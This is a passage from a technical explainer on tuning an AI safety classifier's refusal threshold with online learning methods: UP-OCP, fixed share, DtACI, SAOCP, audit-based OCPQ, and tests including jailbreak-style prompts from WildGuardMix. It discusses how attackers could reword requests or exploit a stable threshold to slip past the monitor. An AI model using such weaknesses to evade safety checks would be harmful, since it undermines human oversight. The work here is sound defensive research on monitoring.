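This is awkward for a safety system, where the target is usually a limit the operator would rather stay under. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for slightly fewer misses than the real target, a correction that works for any such algorithm. An adjustment proportional to 1/√*T* doesn't worsen the rate at which the guarantee converges. They present this as a heuristic, and the operator still has to choose the size of the adjustment.

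### Why symmetric betting does worse at small targets

Podkopaev, Xu and Lee (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*, set conformal intervals by betting before UP-OCP did. They used a scheme that Krichevsky and Trofimov (KT) devised in 1981 for betting on coin tosses. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, had already extended it to outcomes anywhere between −1 and 1. Like UP-OCP, the KT method sets *b* to a stake and has no step size. Liu and colleagues show that it is also a universal portfolio with the same prior, and differs from UP-OCP only in its pair of assets.

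The KT assets treat a miss and a catch like the two sides of a coin. With a 1% target, a miss multiplies the first asset by 1.99 and the second by 0.01, while a catch multiplies them by 0.99 and 1.01. In UP-OCP's market, a miss multiplies the first asset by 100. Misses should be rare, so a fair bet on one should pay about 100 to 1, but KT's assets pay less than 2 to 1. KT can bet at most its whole wealth, while UP-OCP can stake up to 1/α times its wealth without risking bankruptcy.

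This matters for the guarantee because the proof relies on the benchmark growing quickly when the miss rate is wrong. Every fixed bet in KT's market is also available in UP-OCP's, so UP-OCP's benchmark is always at least as large, and often much larger. The same number of excess misses therefore produces a contradiction sooner. Liu and colleagues' bound for KT has no factor of α(1 − α). At a 1% target, it permits miss rates of 42%, 16% and 6.5% after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 harmful requests, compared with 12.3%, 3.6% and 1.7% for UP-OCP. UP-OCP's advantage shrinks as the target approaches 50%, where the two kinds of error are symmetric.

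KT has one practical advantage on a scale that ends at 1. In the example with a 5% target and scores of 0.8, it never refuses everything, though it misses two of the first five requests and UP-OCP catches all five. KT starts at *b* = 0 and misses the first harmful request, then raises *b* only to 0.475. It misses the fifth request as well and moves *b* to 0.32. The large stakes that give UP-OCP its better bound also make it refuse everything.

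### Tests on forecasts

Liu and colleagues tested UP-OCP on the share prices of four companies, electricity demand in New South Wales and three kinds of simulated errors. For American Express, they forecast each day's opening price from 2008 to 2018 with Prophet, a standard forecasting program that they refitted daily, and aimed for intervals that contain the true price 95% of the time. In the sinusoid test, they simulated the errors directly for 3,000 rounds, as a wave that repeats every 200 rounds with a little random noise.

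The comparison includes KT and four other methods. DtACI is a version of adaptive conformal inference that combines several step sizes and gives more weight to those that have worked well. SF-OGD is gradient descent with steps scaled by the size of past gradients. The P and PI controllers, which come from engineering, adjust *b* in response to the latest error, and the PI controller also responds to the accumulated error.

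| Method | Coverage, American Express | Longest run of misses | Average interval width | Coverage, sinusoid | Average width, sinusoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-OCP | 93.2% | 4 | 14.8 | 93.1% | 21.1 |
| KT | 92.0% | 15 | 16.9 | 92.8% | 26.9 |
| DtACI | 95.6% | 6 | infinite | 94.2% | infinite |
| SF-OGD (tuned) | 94.8% | 3 | 16.4 | 95.0% | 28.6 |
| P controller (tuned) | 94.2% | 7 | 16.8 | 95.0% | 22.8 |
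| PI controller (tuned) | 94.1% | 5 | 16.1 | 95.0% | 22.8 |

UP-OCP beat KT on every measure in the table. The longest run of misses shows the benefit of asymmetric betting most clearly. KT's intervals missed on 15 days in a row before they had widened enough, while UP-OCP's longest run was only four days.

UP-OCP produced narrower intervals than the tuned methods but missed more often. Its miss rate on American Express was 6.8%, more than a third above the 5% target. Liu and colleagues consider a gap of this size often unimportant in practice, but it might matter to an operator who had promised 5%. Coverage was between 93.1% and 93.3% on all four shares, the electricity data and the sinusoid, as expected from a rule that errs towards too many misses. It was slightly above 95% on the other two simulations, whose first 300 rounds were a burn-in period.

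For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues ran the methods at 50 targets and compared average interval widths at the same achieved coverage. On the American Express data, UP-OCP had the narrowest intervals at every coverage level between 75% and 95%. On simulated errors with a constant trend and random spikes, however, the tuned P controller's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 566 and coverage of 94.9%, compared with 592 and 95.2% for UP-OCP.

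The tuned methods also had an unfair advantage, because Liu and colleagues picked each method's settings after seeing how they performed on the test data, which is impossible with live traffic. A poor choice can be disastrous. On American Express, SF-OGD worked best with a learning rate of 25, but at 0.01 its coverage fell almost to zero. UP-OCP came close to the best tuned methods without any such choice, which is the strongest result in these experiments.

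Averages can still hide settings that would be harmful in a refusal system. In the sinusoid test, the errors peak at about 18, so no interval needs to be wider than about 36. UP-OCP's intervals were wider than 43 in a tenth of the rounds. A forecaster loses some precision when an interval is too wide, but a refusal system on a scale that ends at 1 may refuse everything. Liu and colleagues criticise DtACI for reaching its target with infinite intervals, and for refusals any *b* of 1 or more has the same effect as an infinite interval.

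Liu and colleagues say that none of the data came from an adversary, and that a proper test would need a hostile sequence constructed for each algorithm. The theorem covers such sequences, but the good average widths were observed on share prices, electricity demand and simulated noise. People who reword requests after a refusal could produce quite different patterns.

Bharti and colleagues' simulations are closer to the refusal setting in one respect, because some of the scores lie between 0 and 1. Their method, POGO, extends UP-OCP to overlapping groups by adding up one stake for each group a case belongs to. With 50 groups, 50,000 rounds and coverage targets from 90% to 99%, POGO kept coverage in the worst group within three percentage points of the target. At a 99% target, that margin would allow a miss rate of 4% instead of 1%. Bharti and colleagues left plain UP-OCP out of this comparison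 because it controls only the overall rate. They report that its coverage by group was 70% or less in these simulations.

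## What does the guarantee say when traffic shifts?

The regret guarantee holds however traffic shifts, but it compares the learner only with fixed thresholds. If every fixed threshold does badly on changing traffic, a learner with no regret can do just as badly. Stronger guarantees compare the learner with thresholds that change over time, but their regret bounds loosen as they allow more change.

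### The order of requests does not affect the benchmark

A fixed threshold's total loss is a sum over requests, so it does not depend on their order, just as the final wealth of a constant rebalanced portfolio does not depend on the order of returns. The benchmark is therefore the same whether the same requests arrive in a steady mixture or in an order that makes the traffic change completely halfway through.

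Suppose a million requests all have a risk score of 0.5. The first half are harmless, and the second half are harmful because a phrase they contain has become code for something else. Each error adds 1 to the loss. A threshold of 0.5 or below refuses all the requests, including the harmless half, and a higher threshold allows them all, including the harmful half. Every fixed threshold therefore produces 500,000 errors, so a learner that is wrong half the time has zero regret. An operator who started with a threshold above 0.5 and lowered it to 0.5 when the harmful requests began would have made no errors.

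If the same requests arrive in random order, every fixed threshold still makes 500,000 errors, but now no method can do much better, because the classifier can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Zero regret is therefore about the best possible result on the shuffled sequence, though it is a very poor result on the original.

If refusing is wrong for the first 500,000 of a million requests and right for the rest, Hedge with 100 candidate thresholds and a learning rate tuned for that many requests makes nearly all of its errors in the second half. By the halfway point, the thresholds that refuse these requests have each made 500,000 errors. Hedge gives more weight to the thresholds that allow them until those thresholds have made as many errors, which happens only at the very end.

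Cover's algorithm has the same problem. *Switching Portfolios* (Singer, 2013) describes a market in which one stock rises by half every day for the first half of the period, then loses three-quarters of its value every day for the second half. A second stock does the reverse. The best constant rebalanced portfolio is an even split, which loses 12.5% a day. Over 20 days it turns $100 into about $7, and Cover's algorithm cannot do better. An investor who held the first stock for ten days and then switched to the second would have turned the same $100 into more than $332,000.

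### Switching portfolios

Singer's remedy is to average over investors who switch between stocks instead of investors who keep fixed proportions. There are too many switching patterns to track individually, but the algorithm gets the same result by taking a small fraction of the money in each stock and spreading it among the others before each day's trading.

The proof is the same as for Cover's fund managers. The algorithm's final wealth is at least that of any one switching pattern multiplied by that pattern's share of the initial money. In the 20-day market, if the algorithm moves 1/20 of the money each day, the pattern that switches after day 10 starts with about 1% of the initial money. The algorithm therefore turns $100 into at least $3,300, without knowing when the market will turn.

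Singer tested the method on four pairs of New York shares over 22 years. It beat Cover's algorithm on all four but never beat the best constant rebalanced portfolio. With Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, for instance, it multiplied the initial money by 52.6, compared with 40.0 for Cover's algorithm. Singer chose the switching rate, one-third a day, after using the same data to see how long it paid to hold shares, so the comparison somewhat favours the method.

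### Fixed share, step by step

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) had already introduced an algorithm of this kind, called fixed share, for a learner choosing among experts. Here the experts are the *N* candidate thresholds, and the algorithm works as follows.

1. Give every threshold a weight of 1/*N*.
2. When a request arrives, draw a threshold with probability equal to its weight and use it to decide.
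3. Once the label is known, multiply each threshold's weight by $e^{-\eta c}$, where *c* is its loss on that request, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Take a fraction ρ of every weight and divide the total equally among all *N* thresholds. Return to step 2.

Fixed share without step 4 is Hedge. Step 4 keeps every weight at ρ/*N* or above, so a threshold that has done badly for a long time can regain weight quickly. In the two-phase example, suppose ρ is one in a million and η is about 0.014. After the requests become harmful, fixed share makes about 740 errors before it adapts, compared with almost 500,000 for Hedge.

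Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound against every sequence of thresholds that switches *k* times. Regret is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln N + k\ln\frac{N}{\rho} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho}\right] + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Setting ρ = *k*/(*T* − 1) and choosing the best η turns this into

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\left[(k+1)\ln N + (T-1)\,H\!\left(\frac{k}{T-1}\right)\right]},$$

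where $H(x) = -x\ln x - (1-x)\ln(1-x)$. The first term in the brackets is the price of not knowing which *k* + 1 thresholds to use, and the second is the price of not knowing when to switch.

A counting argument leads to nearly the same formula. The Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture 8* (2015) gives the number of sequences with exactly *k* switches as $\binom{T-1}{k}N(N-1)^k$. If a learner ran Hedge with each of these sequences as a separate expert, the logarithm of their number would replace ln *N* in Hedge's bound. Fixed share gets essentially the same guarantee with only *N* weights.

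The table applies the formula to a million requests and 100 thresholds.

| Switches allowed | Regret at most | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,517 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 3,466 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 9,375 | 0.94% |
| 100 | 27,300 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 79,100 | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 226,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 627,000 | 63% |

The guarantee is very good for the two-phase example with one switch, where it permits at most 3,466 expected errors. It becomes useless at 100,000 switches, because it then permits more errors than tossing a coin for every request, which would be wrong half the time.

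The percentages are less reassuring when harm is rare. In the running example, a regret of 3,466 is compatible with missing all 100 harmful requests. A small-loss bound again helps, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' analysis covers this too. If *C* is the expression in square brackets in the second formula and *L*\* is the loss of the best sequence with *k* switches, regret is at most √(2*L*\**C*) + *C* for a suitable η.

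Letting every request through for a year gives a total loss of 36,500. Suppose the best sequence of thresholds loses 20 a day, or 7,300 over the year. The bound on regret is then about 2,300 if that sequence switches 12 times and about 17,200 if it switches every day, compared with the earlier bound of 264 for a fixed threshold. Even with daily switches, the learner's total loss is at most about 24,500. The guarantee is still informative here because 364 switches are few compared with 365 million requests.

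### A limit on change takes the place of stationarity

No algorithm can compete with a benchmark whose threshold changes unpredictably at every request. Suppose every request scores 0.5 and a fair coin decides whether it is harmful. Any learner is wrong half the time on average, while some sequence of thresholds is right every time. Expected regret is therefore *T*/2, as it was for the bisecting sequence. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) gives this lower bound as the reason for limiting the number of switches.

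The guarantee therefore doesn't need traffic to be stationary, but it is useful only if traffic doesn't change too often. Average regret tends to zero if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of requests. This holds even if an adversary chooses the size and timing of the changes. If frequent changes follow a known pattern, such as weekdays and weekends, the operator can run a separate learner for each state, as with portfolios.

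The limit is still an assumption about the future, and the theorem doesn't show that traffic will stay within it. Attackers who can invent a new wording every hour may exceed any limit based on last year's logs. The standard tuning of fixed share also requires a value for *k* in advance. Singer offers a version that doesn't need *k* and makes switching less likely the longer a stock has been held, but its running time grows with the square of the number of periods.

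### Slow drift

Counting switches exaggerates slow change. If the best threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.3 in 500 steps of 0.001, the count is 500, although the total movement is only 0.5. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a moving sequence of choices, and bounds on it often depend on total movement. For strictness values $u_1, \ldots, u_T$, this is

$$P = \sum_{t=2}^{T} |u_t - u_{t-1}|.$$

Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, give such a bound for gradient descent on pinball loss with a fixed step γ:

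$$\frac{3(1+\gamma)^2}{2\gamma}(P+1) + \frac{\gamma T}{2}.$$

A larger step reduces the part of the bound that depends on movement but increases the part that depends on time. For a year's 36,500 harmful requests and a total movement of 1, the best step is about 0.013, and the average regret is at most 0.013 per request. For a total movement of 10, the best step is about 0.03 and the bound is 0.031. With a 5% target, refusing everything has a pinball loss of at most 0.05 per request, so both bounds rule out a learner that does much worse than the moving benchmark. For a total movement of 100, the bound is about 0.10, which is too large to rule out such a learner.

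### DtACI

The operator can't choose the best step size without knowing how much the traffic will change. Gibbs and Candès designed DtACI for this situation. It runs several copies of adaptive conformal inference, each with a different step size, and weights them using fixed share. Their experiments used eight copies, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. After each label, every copy updates, and copies with lower pinball loss gain weight. Fixed share gives recent losses more influence, so weight can shift to a different step size when the traffic changes.

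The bound applies to every interval of a length that the user picks in advance, which was 500 rounds in the DtACI experiments. In one simulation, the jumps in the data were small, then 20 times as large, then small again. An older method that weighs all past losses about equally was slow to raise its step when the jumps grew, and never lowered it after they shrank. DtACI adjusted both times. On data that never changed, DtACI did slightly worse than the older method because it always keeps some weight on larger steps.

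Because of this flexibility, DtACI also loses its exact long-run guarantee. Its miss rate is certain to approach the target only if the sharing and learning rates shrink to zero, which would gradually remove its ability to adapt. Gibbs and Candès recommend keeping the rates constant, and found the resulting bias too small to matter in their examples.

DtACI can also produce unlimited prediction sets, which is a more serious problem for refusals. Each copy adjusts a level, the share of recent scores that its current setting would have missed. If the level falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer, which here means refusing every request. Liu and colleagues list this as a general weakness of methods based on adaptive conformal inference.

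A single miss can push a copy's level below zero. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.128, one miss lowers the level from 0.05 to about −0.07, and it stays below zero for the next 12 harmful requests, or about 120,000 requests in the running example. With a target of 1%, one miss pushes four of the eight copies below zero. Averaging across copies reduces this effect because those with smaller steps usually have positive levels, but DtACI still had infinite average widths in the forecasting tests.

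### A burst of misses after a quiet year

The long-run miss rate can stay good during a burst of misses, because each new miss changes the average less as the record grows. A long record also slows UP-OCP's response, since the size of the bet depends on the miss rate to date.

Suppose the target is 5% and that all 36,500 harmful requests in a year score 0.99. The strictness *b* settles near 0.01. Attackers then find a wording that scores 0.1, which the system catches only if *b* is at least 0.9. UP-OCP misses about 56 of these requests in a row before it catches one. That is more than half a day's harmful traffic, yet the overall miss rate rises only from about 5.3% to 5.5%. If the attack had come after 3,650 harmful requests, UP-OCP would have missed about 23 in a row.

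Gradient descent with a step of 0.02 makes about 47 misses in a row however long the quiet period was, because every miss raises *b* by 0.019. A larger step shortens this run but causes more unnecessary refusals during the quiet period, and no choice of step avoids that trade-off. A step of 0.1, for example, would cut the run to about ten, but each miss during the quiet period would raise *b* from about 0.01 to more than 0.10, so the system would often refuse requests that score 0.9 when a threshold of 0.99 was enough.

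### Guarantees on every interval

A bound on regret over every interval limits how long a learner can lag behind a change. To be useful, the bound must be smaller for shorter intervals. Orabona points out that a single bound for intervals of all lengths must be at least of order √*T* over *T* requests in the worst case, so for a million requests it is of no use on intervals shorter than about a thousand.

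Fixed share achieves this for one chosen length. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that, with suitable tuning, its regret on any interval of up to τ requests is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2}\ln(eN\tau)}.$$

For 100 thresholds and intervals of 1,000 requests, this bound is 79 per interval, or 7.9% of requests. Responding faster to shifts means accepting a weaker guarantee on steady traffic. A million requests contain 1,000 such intervals, so the bounds together allow total regret of up to 79,000, compared with a bound of 1,517 for Hedge tuned to the whole sequence.

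Daniely and colleagues give an algorithm whose guarantee covers intervals of every length. It starts fresh copies of an ordinary learner at regular times, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 requests and so on. It draws one copy at random for each decision, favouring those that have done well recently. New copies have learned nothing from the old traffic, so they can respond quickly after a change, while long-lived copies do better on steady traffic. About 20 copies are running at the millionth request, so the algorithm needs only modest computing power. Its regret on every interval is within a logarithmic factor of what a learner built for that interval alone could guarantee. It also competes with switching benchmarks without needing to know the number of switches.

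The constants are large, however. For 100 thresholds near the end of a million requests, the published bound is about 840 times the square root of the interval's length. On any interval shorter than about 700,000 requests, that allows more than one error per request, so the theorem establishes the growth rate but rules out almost nothing at this scale.

*SAOCP*, the method in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, adapts this approach to conformal prediction. For scores between 0 and 1, its pinball regret on any interval of length *L* is at most 15√(*L*(ln *T* + 1)). With a million harmful requests, this bound exceeds *L* for intervals shorter than about 3,300. With a 5% target, the bound falls below the loss from refusing everything only for intervals longer than about 1.3 million requests, which is more than the whole sequence contains.

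Gibbs and Candès' bound for ordinary gradient descent also holds on every interval, and is much smaller here. With γ = 0.02 and a benchmark that stays fixed within the interval, it is about 78 + 0.01*L*, which falls below the loss from refusing everything once *L* reaches about 2,000. However, the average regret it permits never drops below 0.01. The fixed-step rule also has a limit on misses over any stretch, and SAOCP has no comparable limit without further assumptions. Bhatnagar and colleagues' proof that SAOCP's miss rate is approximately right on every interval assumes that the scores have well-behaved distributions and that the correct quantile doesn't move much within the interval.

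The case for SAOCP therefore rests mainly on its test results. Bhatnagar and colleagues ran 4,227 daily time series with a 90% coverage target and measured how far coverage strayed from the target in each series' worst window of 20 predictions. With Prophet's forecasts, the average was 17 percentage points for SAOCP, 22 for gradient descent with shrinking steps and 61 for standard conformal prediction, which weighs all past errors equally. An early version of DtACI strayed by 40 points, but by only 21 when it predicted the size of the error directly instead of a quantile level. These are large improvements, but even SAOCP could miss more than a quarter of cases in a bad window. Some deviation is unavoidable in windows this short, since two misses in 20 are exactly on target and five are 15 points off.

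Risk scores have a known maximum, so Liu and colleagues' objection that SAOCP requires one doesn't apply here. A more relevant limitation is that the learner needs the loss that every candidate threshold would have produced. Daniely and colleagues prove that no comparable interval guarantee is possible when the learner receives only the loss of its own choice. To keep its overall regret low, such a learner must rarely try the option that looks worse, so it can fail to detect when that option becomes the better one.

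### The cost of changing often

The bounds so far include no penalty for changing the threshold. Investors pay commission when they trade, and changing a safety threshold has drawbacks too. An operator who keeps moving it gives different answers to identical requests, which makes refusals harder to explain and appeals harder to settle.

*Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) adds such costs to the regret bound for fixed share. It first limits how far the weights can move after one request. The sum of their absolute changes is at most η times the gap between the highest and lowest losses, plus 2ρ(1 − 1/*N*). For a million requests and 100 thresholds, this limit is about 0.014 with the tuning for one switch and about 0.32 with the tuning for 1,000 switches. The tuning that responds faster to change can therefore move the weights over 20 times as far after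 a single error. The total cost of changes adds a term to the regret bound that grows with both η and ρ, so higher costs favour smaller values of both, which make recovery slower.

The threshold can change less often than step 2 of fixed share suggests. Drawing a new threshold for every request changes it constantly, even if the weights stay the same. The operator can instead keep the previous threshold and replace it only as often as the change in weights requires, which is after at most 0.7% or 16% of requests with the two tunings above. The expected loss is the same if the traffic doesn't depend on the threshold, but users can more easily discover and exploit a threshold that stays in place.

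Singer's results with commission suggest that a switching method can still do well when changes are costly. With a 5% commission on trades in Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, the switching portfolio multiplied the initial money by 15.6, down from 52.6 without commission. The multiple for Cover's algorithm, adjusted for commission, fell from 40.0 to 4.0 because the algorithm has to trade every day to keep its proportions. A portfolio concentrated in one stock needs little rebalancing until the market turns.

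## What if the threshold affects which labels are seen and who sends requests?

A stock exchange publishes every price, whatever an investor owns, and a small investor's trades don't move those prices. Someone tuning a safety threshold may have neither advantage. Reviewers may never look at the requests that the system let through, and users may send different requests once they learn what it refuses. Random audits can supply the missing labels, but when harm is rare, reviewers must check many requests to find a few harmful ones. Users' reactions are a harder problem because low regret only means doing nearly as well as the best fixed threshold on the requests actually sent, and users might have sent different requests under that fixed threshold.

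### Labels from one side of the threshold

The bounds so far assume full feedback, meaning the operator eventually learns whether every relevant request was harmful. If reviewers instead check only refused requests, then at a threshold of 0.5 in the running example they label 4,080 requests a day, 80 of them harmful. The operator can work out from these labels that a threshold of 0.9 would have let through 40 more harmful requests and 3,800 more harmless ones. But reviewers never see the 20 harmful requests that the 0.5 threshold lets through, so the operator can't calculate the miss rate or tell whether a lower threshold would be better.

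Adaptive conformal inference fails badly with these labels. With a 5% target and a step of 0.02, every catch raises the threshold by 0.001, and nothing lowers it because no misses are recorded. Starting from 0.5, the threshold reaches 0.9 after 400 catches, which takes between five and ten days. The system then misses 60% of harmful requests while its records show a miss rate of zero. If the operator hears only about misses, the threshold falls instead, and 27 reports are enough to make the system refuse everything.

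Regret is easier to control with one-sided labels, which come only from allowed requests, because it depends only on differences in loss between thresholds. The operator can measure every loss relative to refusing, so that refusing has a loss of 0, allowing a harmful request has a loss of 1, and allowing a harmless one has a loss of −0.001. The operator can then calculate the relative loss of each decision, even though it never finds out which refusals were right.

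*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a problem with this structure. A language model answers a question only if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and users give a thumbs up or down to the answers they receive. The user's verdict applies to every threshold at which the model would have answered. When the model abstains, every threshold at which it would have abstained incurs the same fixed loss. For *N* thresholds, these inferences reduce the regret bound from order √(*TN* ln *N*), for a learner that uses only the loss of the threshold it chose, to order √(*T* ln *N*), the same as with full feedback. The bound holds against an adaptive adversary.

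This is hard to apply to refusals because the learner must occasionally allow requests it would normally refuse, or it gets no labels showing whether they were harmless. Drawing the threshold at random allows some of these requests automatically. A wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm, but an operator who uses this method to learn about dangerous requests will let some harmful ones through.

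### Random audits

An operator can avoid that by sending randomly chosen requests to reviewers, whatever the system decided about them. If each request has a probability ε of being audited, the operator counts each audited label 1/ε times, a method called inverse-probability weighting. With a 1% audit rate, one audited harmful request that scored 0.43 counts as 100 misses for every threshold above 0.43 and as 100 catches for every threshold at or below it. The estimated losses are correct on average for all thresholds, including those the system has never used, because each request has a 1% chance of contributing 100 times its true loss.

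They can still be very imprecise when harm is rare. Auditing 1% of a million requests means labelling 10,000, of which one is harmful on average. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 misses 20 harmful requests a day. On 82% of days the audit finds none of them, so the estimate is zero. On the other days the estimate is 100 or more. Over a year, the threshold misses 7,300 harmful requests, and the estimate of that total is typically off by about 850, or 12%.

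An operator can compare two thresholds much more precisely by concentrating audits on the requests that score between them. For thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, there are 36,015 such requests. The lower threshold is worthwhile if more than 36 of them are harmful, and 15 are. With 10,000 audits spread evenly over all traffic, the estimate of the harmful count has a typical error of 39, so one day's audit can't settle the question. Putting all 10,000 audits in that band reduces the typical error to 6. The operator must still audit some requests outside the band, because no weighting can correct for requests that had no chance of an audit.

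The worst-case theory is less encouraging. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) proves a regret bound of 2*T*√(2 ln *N*/*k*) for a learner that chooses among *N* thresholds and sees *k* labels over *T* requests. The bound on average regret per request therefore depends on the number of labels and not on the volume of traffic. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives a lower bound of the same form, which no algorithm can beat. With 100 thresholds and 10,000 labels for a day's million requests, the upper bound allows a regret of about 61,000 misses, even if only 100 of those requests are harmful.

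Choosing audits adaptively doesn't help in the worst case either, because the savings depend on patterns in the traffic. In simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 experts, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that a learner choosing which labels to collect needed far fewer of them, with only slightly higher regret. But in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) prove that adaptive auditing can't improve on a fixed audit rate against a hostile sequence in their setting.

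### Learning from audits alone

In each round, Skalse and colleagues' learner either makes a prediction or queries the correct answer, never both, so it gets no feedback on its predictions. This could describe a safety monitor that is cheap to run and passes some requests to a human instead of deciding them itself.

The prediction is a set of possible answers that grows with a margin *m*, from only the classifier's top-ranked answer at *m* = 0 to every answer at *m* = 1. The algorithm, OCPQ (online conformal prediction with queries), keeps an estimated total reward *Z* for each of *N* margins.

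1. With probability ε, ask for the correct answer and make no prediction.
2. Otherwise, draw a margin with probability proportional to $e^{\eta Z}$ and output its set.
3. If there was no query, add 1 to every total. If there was, add 1 − (1 − *R*)/ε to each, where *R* is the reward that this margin would have earned.

A margin earns 1 − *m*(1 − β) if its set contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, so smaller sets earn more as long as they are right. The operator chooses β, which acts roughly as a minimum for coverage. The update in step 3 is inverse-probability weighting in a slightly different form, and its average is the true reward:

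$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 + \varepsilon\left(1-\frac{1-R}{\varepsilon}\right) = R.$$

Skalse and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \varepsilon T + \frac{\eta T}{\varepsilon}.$$

The first term comes from not knowing the best margin, the second from rounds used for queries, and the third from the noise in estimates based on few labels. More queries reduce the noise but use more rounds. Setting ε = *T*^{−1/3} and η = *T*^{−2/3}√(ln *N*) balances the terms and gives *T*^{2/3}(2√(ln *N*) + 1). No algorithm can achieve slower growth in this problem, except in the trivial case β = 1.

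Low regret implies good coverage here by a short argument. A margin of 1 always includes the correct answer and earns β every round, so the best margin earns at least β*T*. The learner earns at most 1 when its set contains the correct answer and nothing otherwise. The share of rounds with a correct set is therefore at least β minus the average regret, and its expected value is at least

$$\beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln N}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

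The table shows what this means with 32 margins.

| Rounds | Share of rounds queried | Labels | Guaranteed coverage falls short of β by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,584 | 4.9% | 419 | 23 points |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 4.7 points |
| 105 million | 0.21% | 223,000 | 1 point |

These figures cover all rounds, and a query counts as a failure even if a human then handles the request correctly. In the running example, a shortfall of 4.7 points is 47,000 requests a day, which could include every harmful one.

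The method can be adapted to count only harmful requests as rounds. It doesn't require identifying which unaudited requests were harmful, because adding 1 to every total leaves the probabilities unchanged. But a year then has only 36,500 rounds, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of 14 points. Auditing the necessary 3% of harmful requests also means auditing 3% of all traffic, or 11 million labels a year, since nobody knows in advance which requests are harmful.

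### A test on safety prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a dataset of plainly worded prompts and prompts rewritten to get past safeguards. They trained a small classifier on only the plain prompts to sort prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. On a separate test split, its accuracy was 78.5% for plain prompts and 59.1% for rewritten ones.

OCPQ then ran separately on 8,584 plain prompts and 6,404 rewritten ones, querying about 5% of rounds each time. Measured coverage stayed above the theoretical bound, usually well above it. On the rewritten prompts, with 64 margins and β at 0.75, the bound guarantees 48% coverage, and measured coverage was 72%. The sets contained three of the 14 classes on average. With eight margins, coverage was 78%, but the sets contained nearly six classes.

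Adaptive conformal inference, which saw every label, produced smaller sets at similar coverage. Skalse and colleagues call the gap surprisingly small, given that OCPQ saw about one label in 20. This is good evidence that sparse audits can work on a stable mix of prompts, but weaker evidence about changing traffic, because the experiment shuffled each group and ran it as a separate stream. The rewritten prompts also existed before the experiment, so nobody wrote them in response to OCPQ. When a set contains both the safe class and a risk class, the system must still decide whether to refuse.

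### More feedback, fewer assumptions

OCPQ's guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* allows an adaptive one, but its learner needs more information. After every round, it must receive feedback on whether its set contained the correct answer and, if so, what that answer was. The learner treats each threshold as an arm of a bandit problem. A bandit learner normally receives only the loss of the option it chose, but this one also uses what it can infer about other thresholds. For example, if the chosen threshold misses, every more lenient threshold would have missed too.

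The resulting bound on the miss rate is loose. In a test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 200 thresholds, 50,000 rounds and a target miss rate of 15%, one term of the bound alone allows the miss rate to exceed the target by 36 percentage points. The measured rate still approached the target, even when the scoring function changed over time. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* that the penalty on large sets shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so low regret does not separately guarantee small sets. For refusals, low regret would therefore not separately limit strictness.

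Gollapudi and colleagues offer such a guarantee for a learner with even less information, which receives feedback only on whether its chosen action succeeded and what that action cost. The success rate approaches its target on any sequence of data, but the total cost approaches the best possible only if the data are independent draws from one distribution.

| Method | What the learner sees | Permitted data source | Guaranteed error shrinks like |
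|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Users' verdicts on answers given | Adaptive | 1/√*T* |
| *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* | Success or failure every round, and the answer after a success | Adaptive | 1/√*T*, plus a further term |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | Success or failure, and cost | Any sequence | 1/√*T* |
| Skalse and colleagues | Answers to random queries only | Oblivious | 1/*T*^{1/3} |

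Learning about success or failure after every harmful request is a strong requirement for a refusal system, because an operator can't know that the system missed a harmful request without knowing that the request was harmful, which is the missing label. Of these four methods, Skalse and colleagues' is therefore the closest match for an operator who relies on audits.

### Late and mistaken labels

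If a label can arrive up to *n* rounds late, Skalse and colleagues suggest running *n* copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy receives its label before its next turn. This multiplies the regret bound by *n*^{1/3}. If labels take up to a day, each copy would handle one request a day. After a year, the guarantee with 32 margins would allow a shortfall of 66 points.

The fixed-step rule copes better with delay. If reviewers report every evening on that day's 100 harmful requests, the telescoping argument still works. With a step of 0.02 and a 5% target, it limits excess misses to 145, compared with 51 without delay. The larger problem is that the threshold now moves in big jumps. If all 100 requests get through on a day when strictness is 0.5, strictness jumps to 2.4 overnight and the system refuses everything for the next 15 days. A step of 0.002 would raise strictness only to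 0.69, but the limit on excess misses would be about 595.

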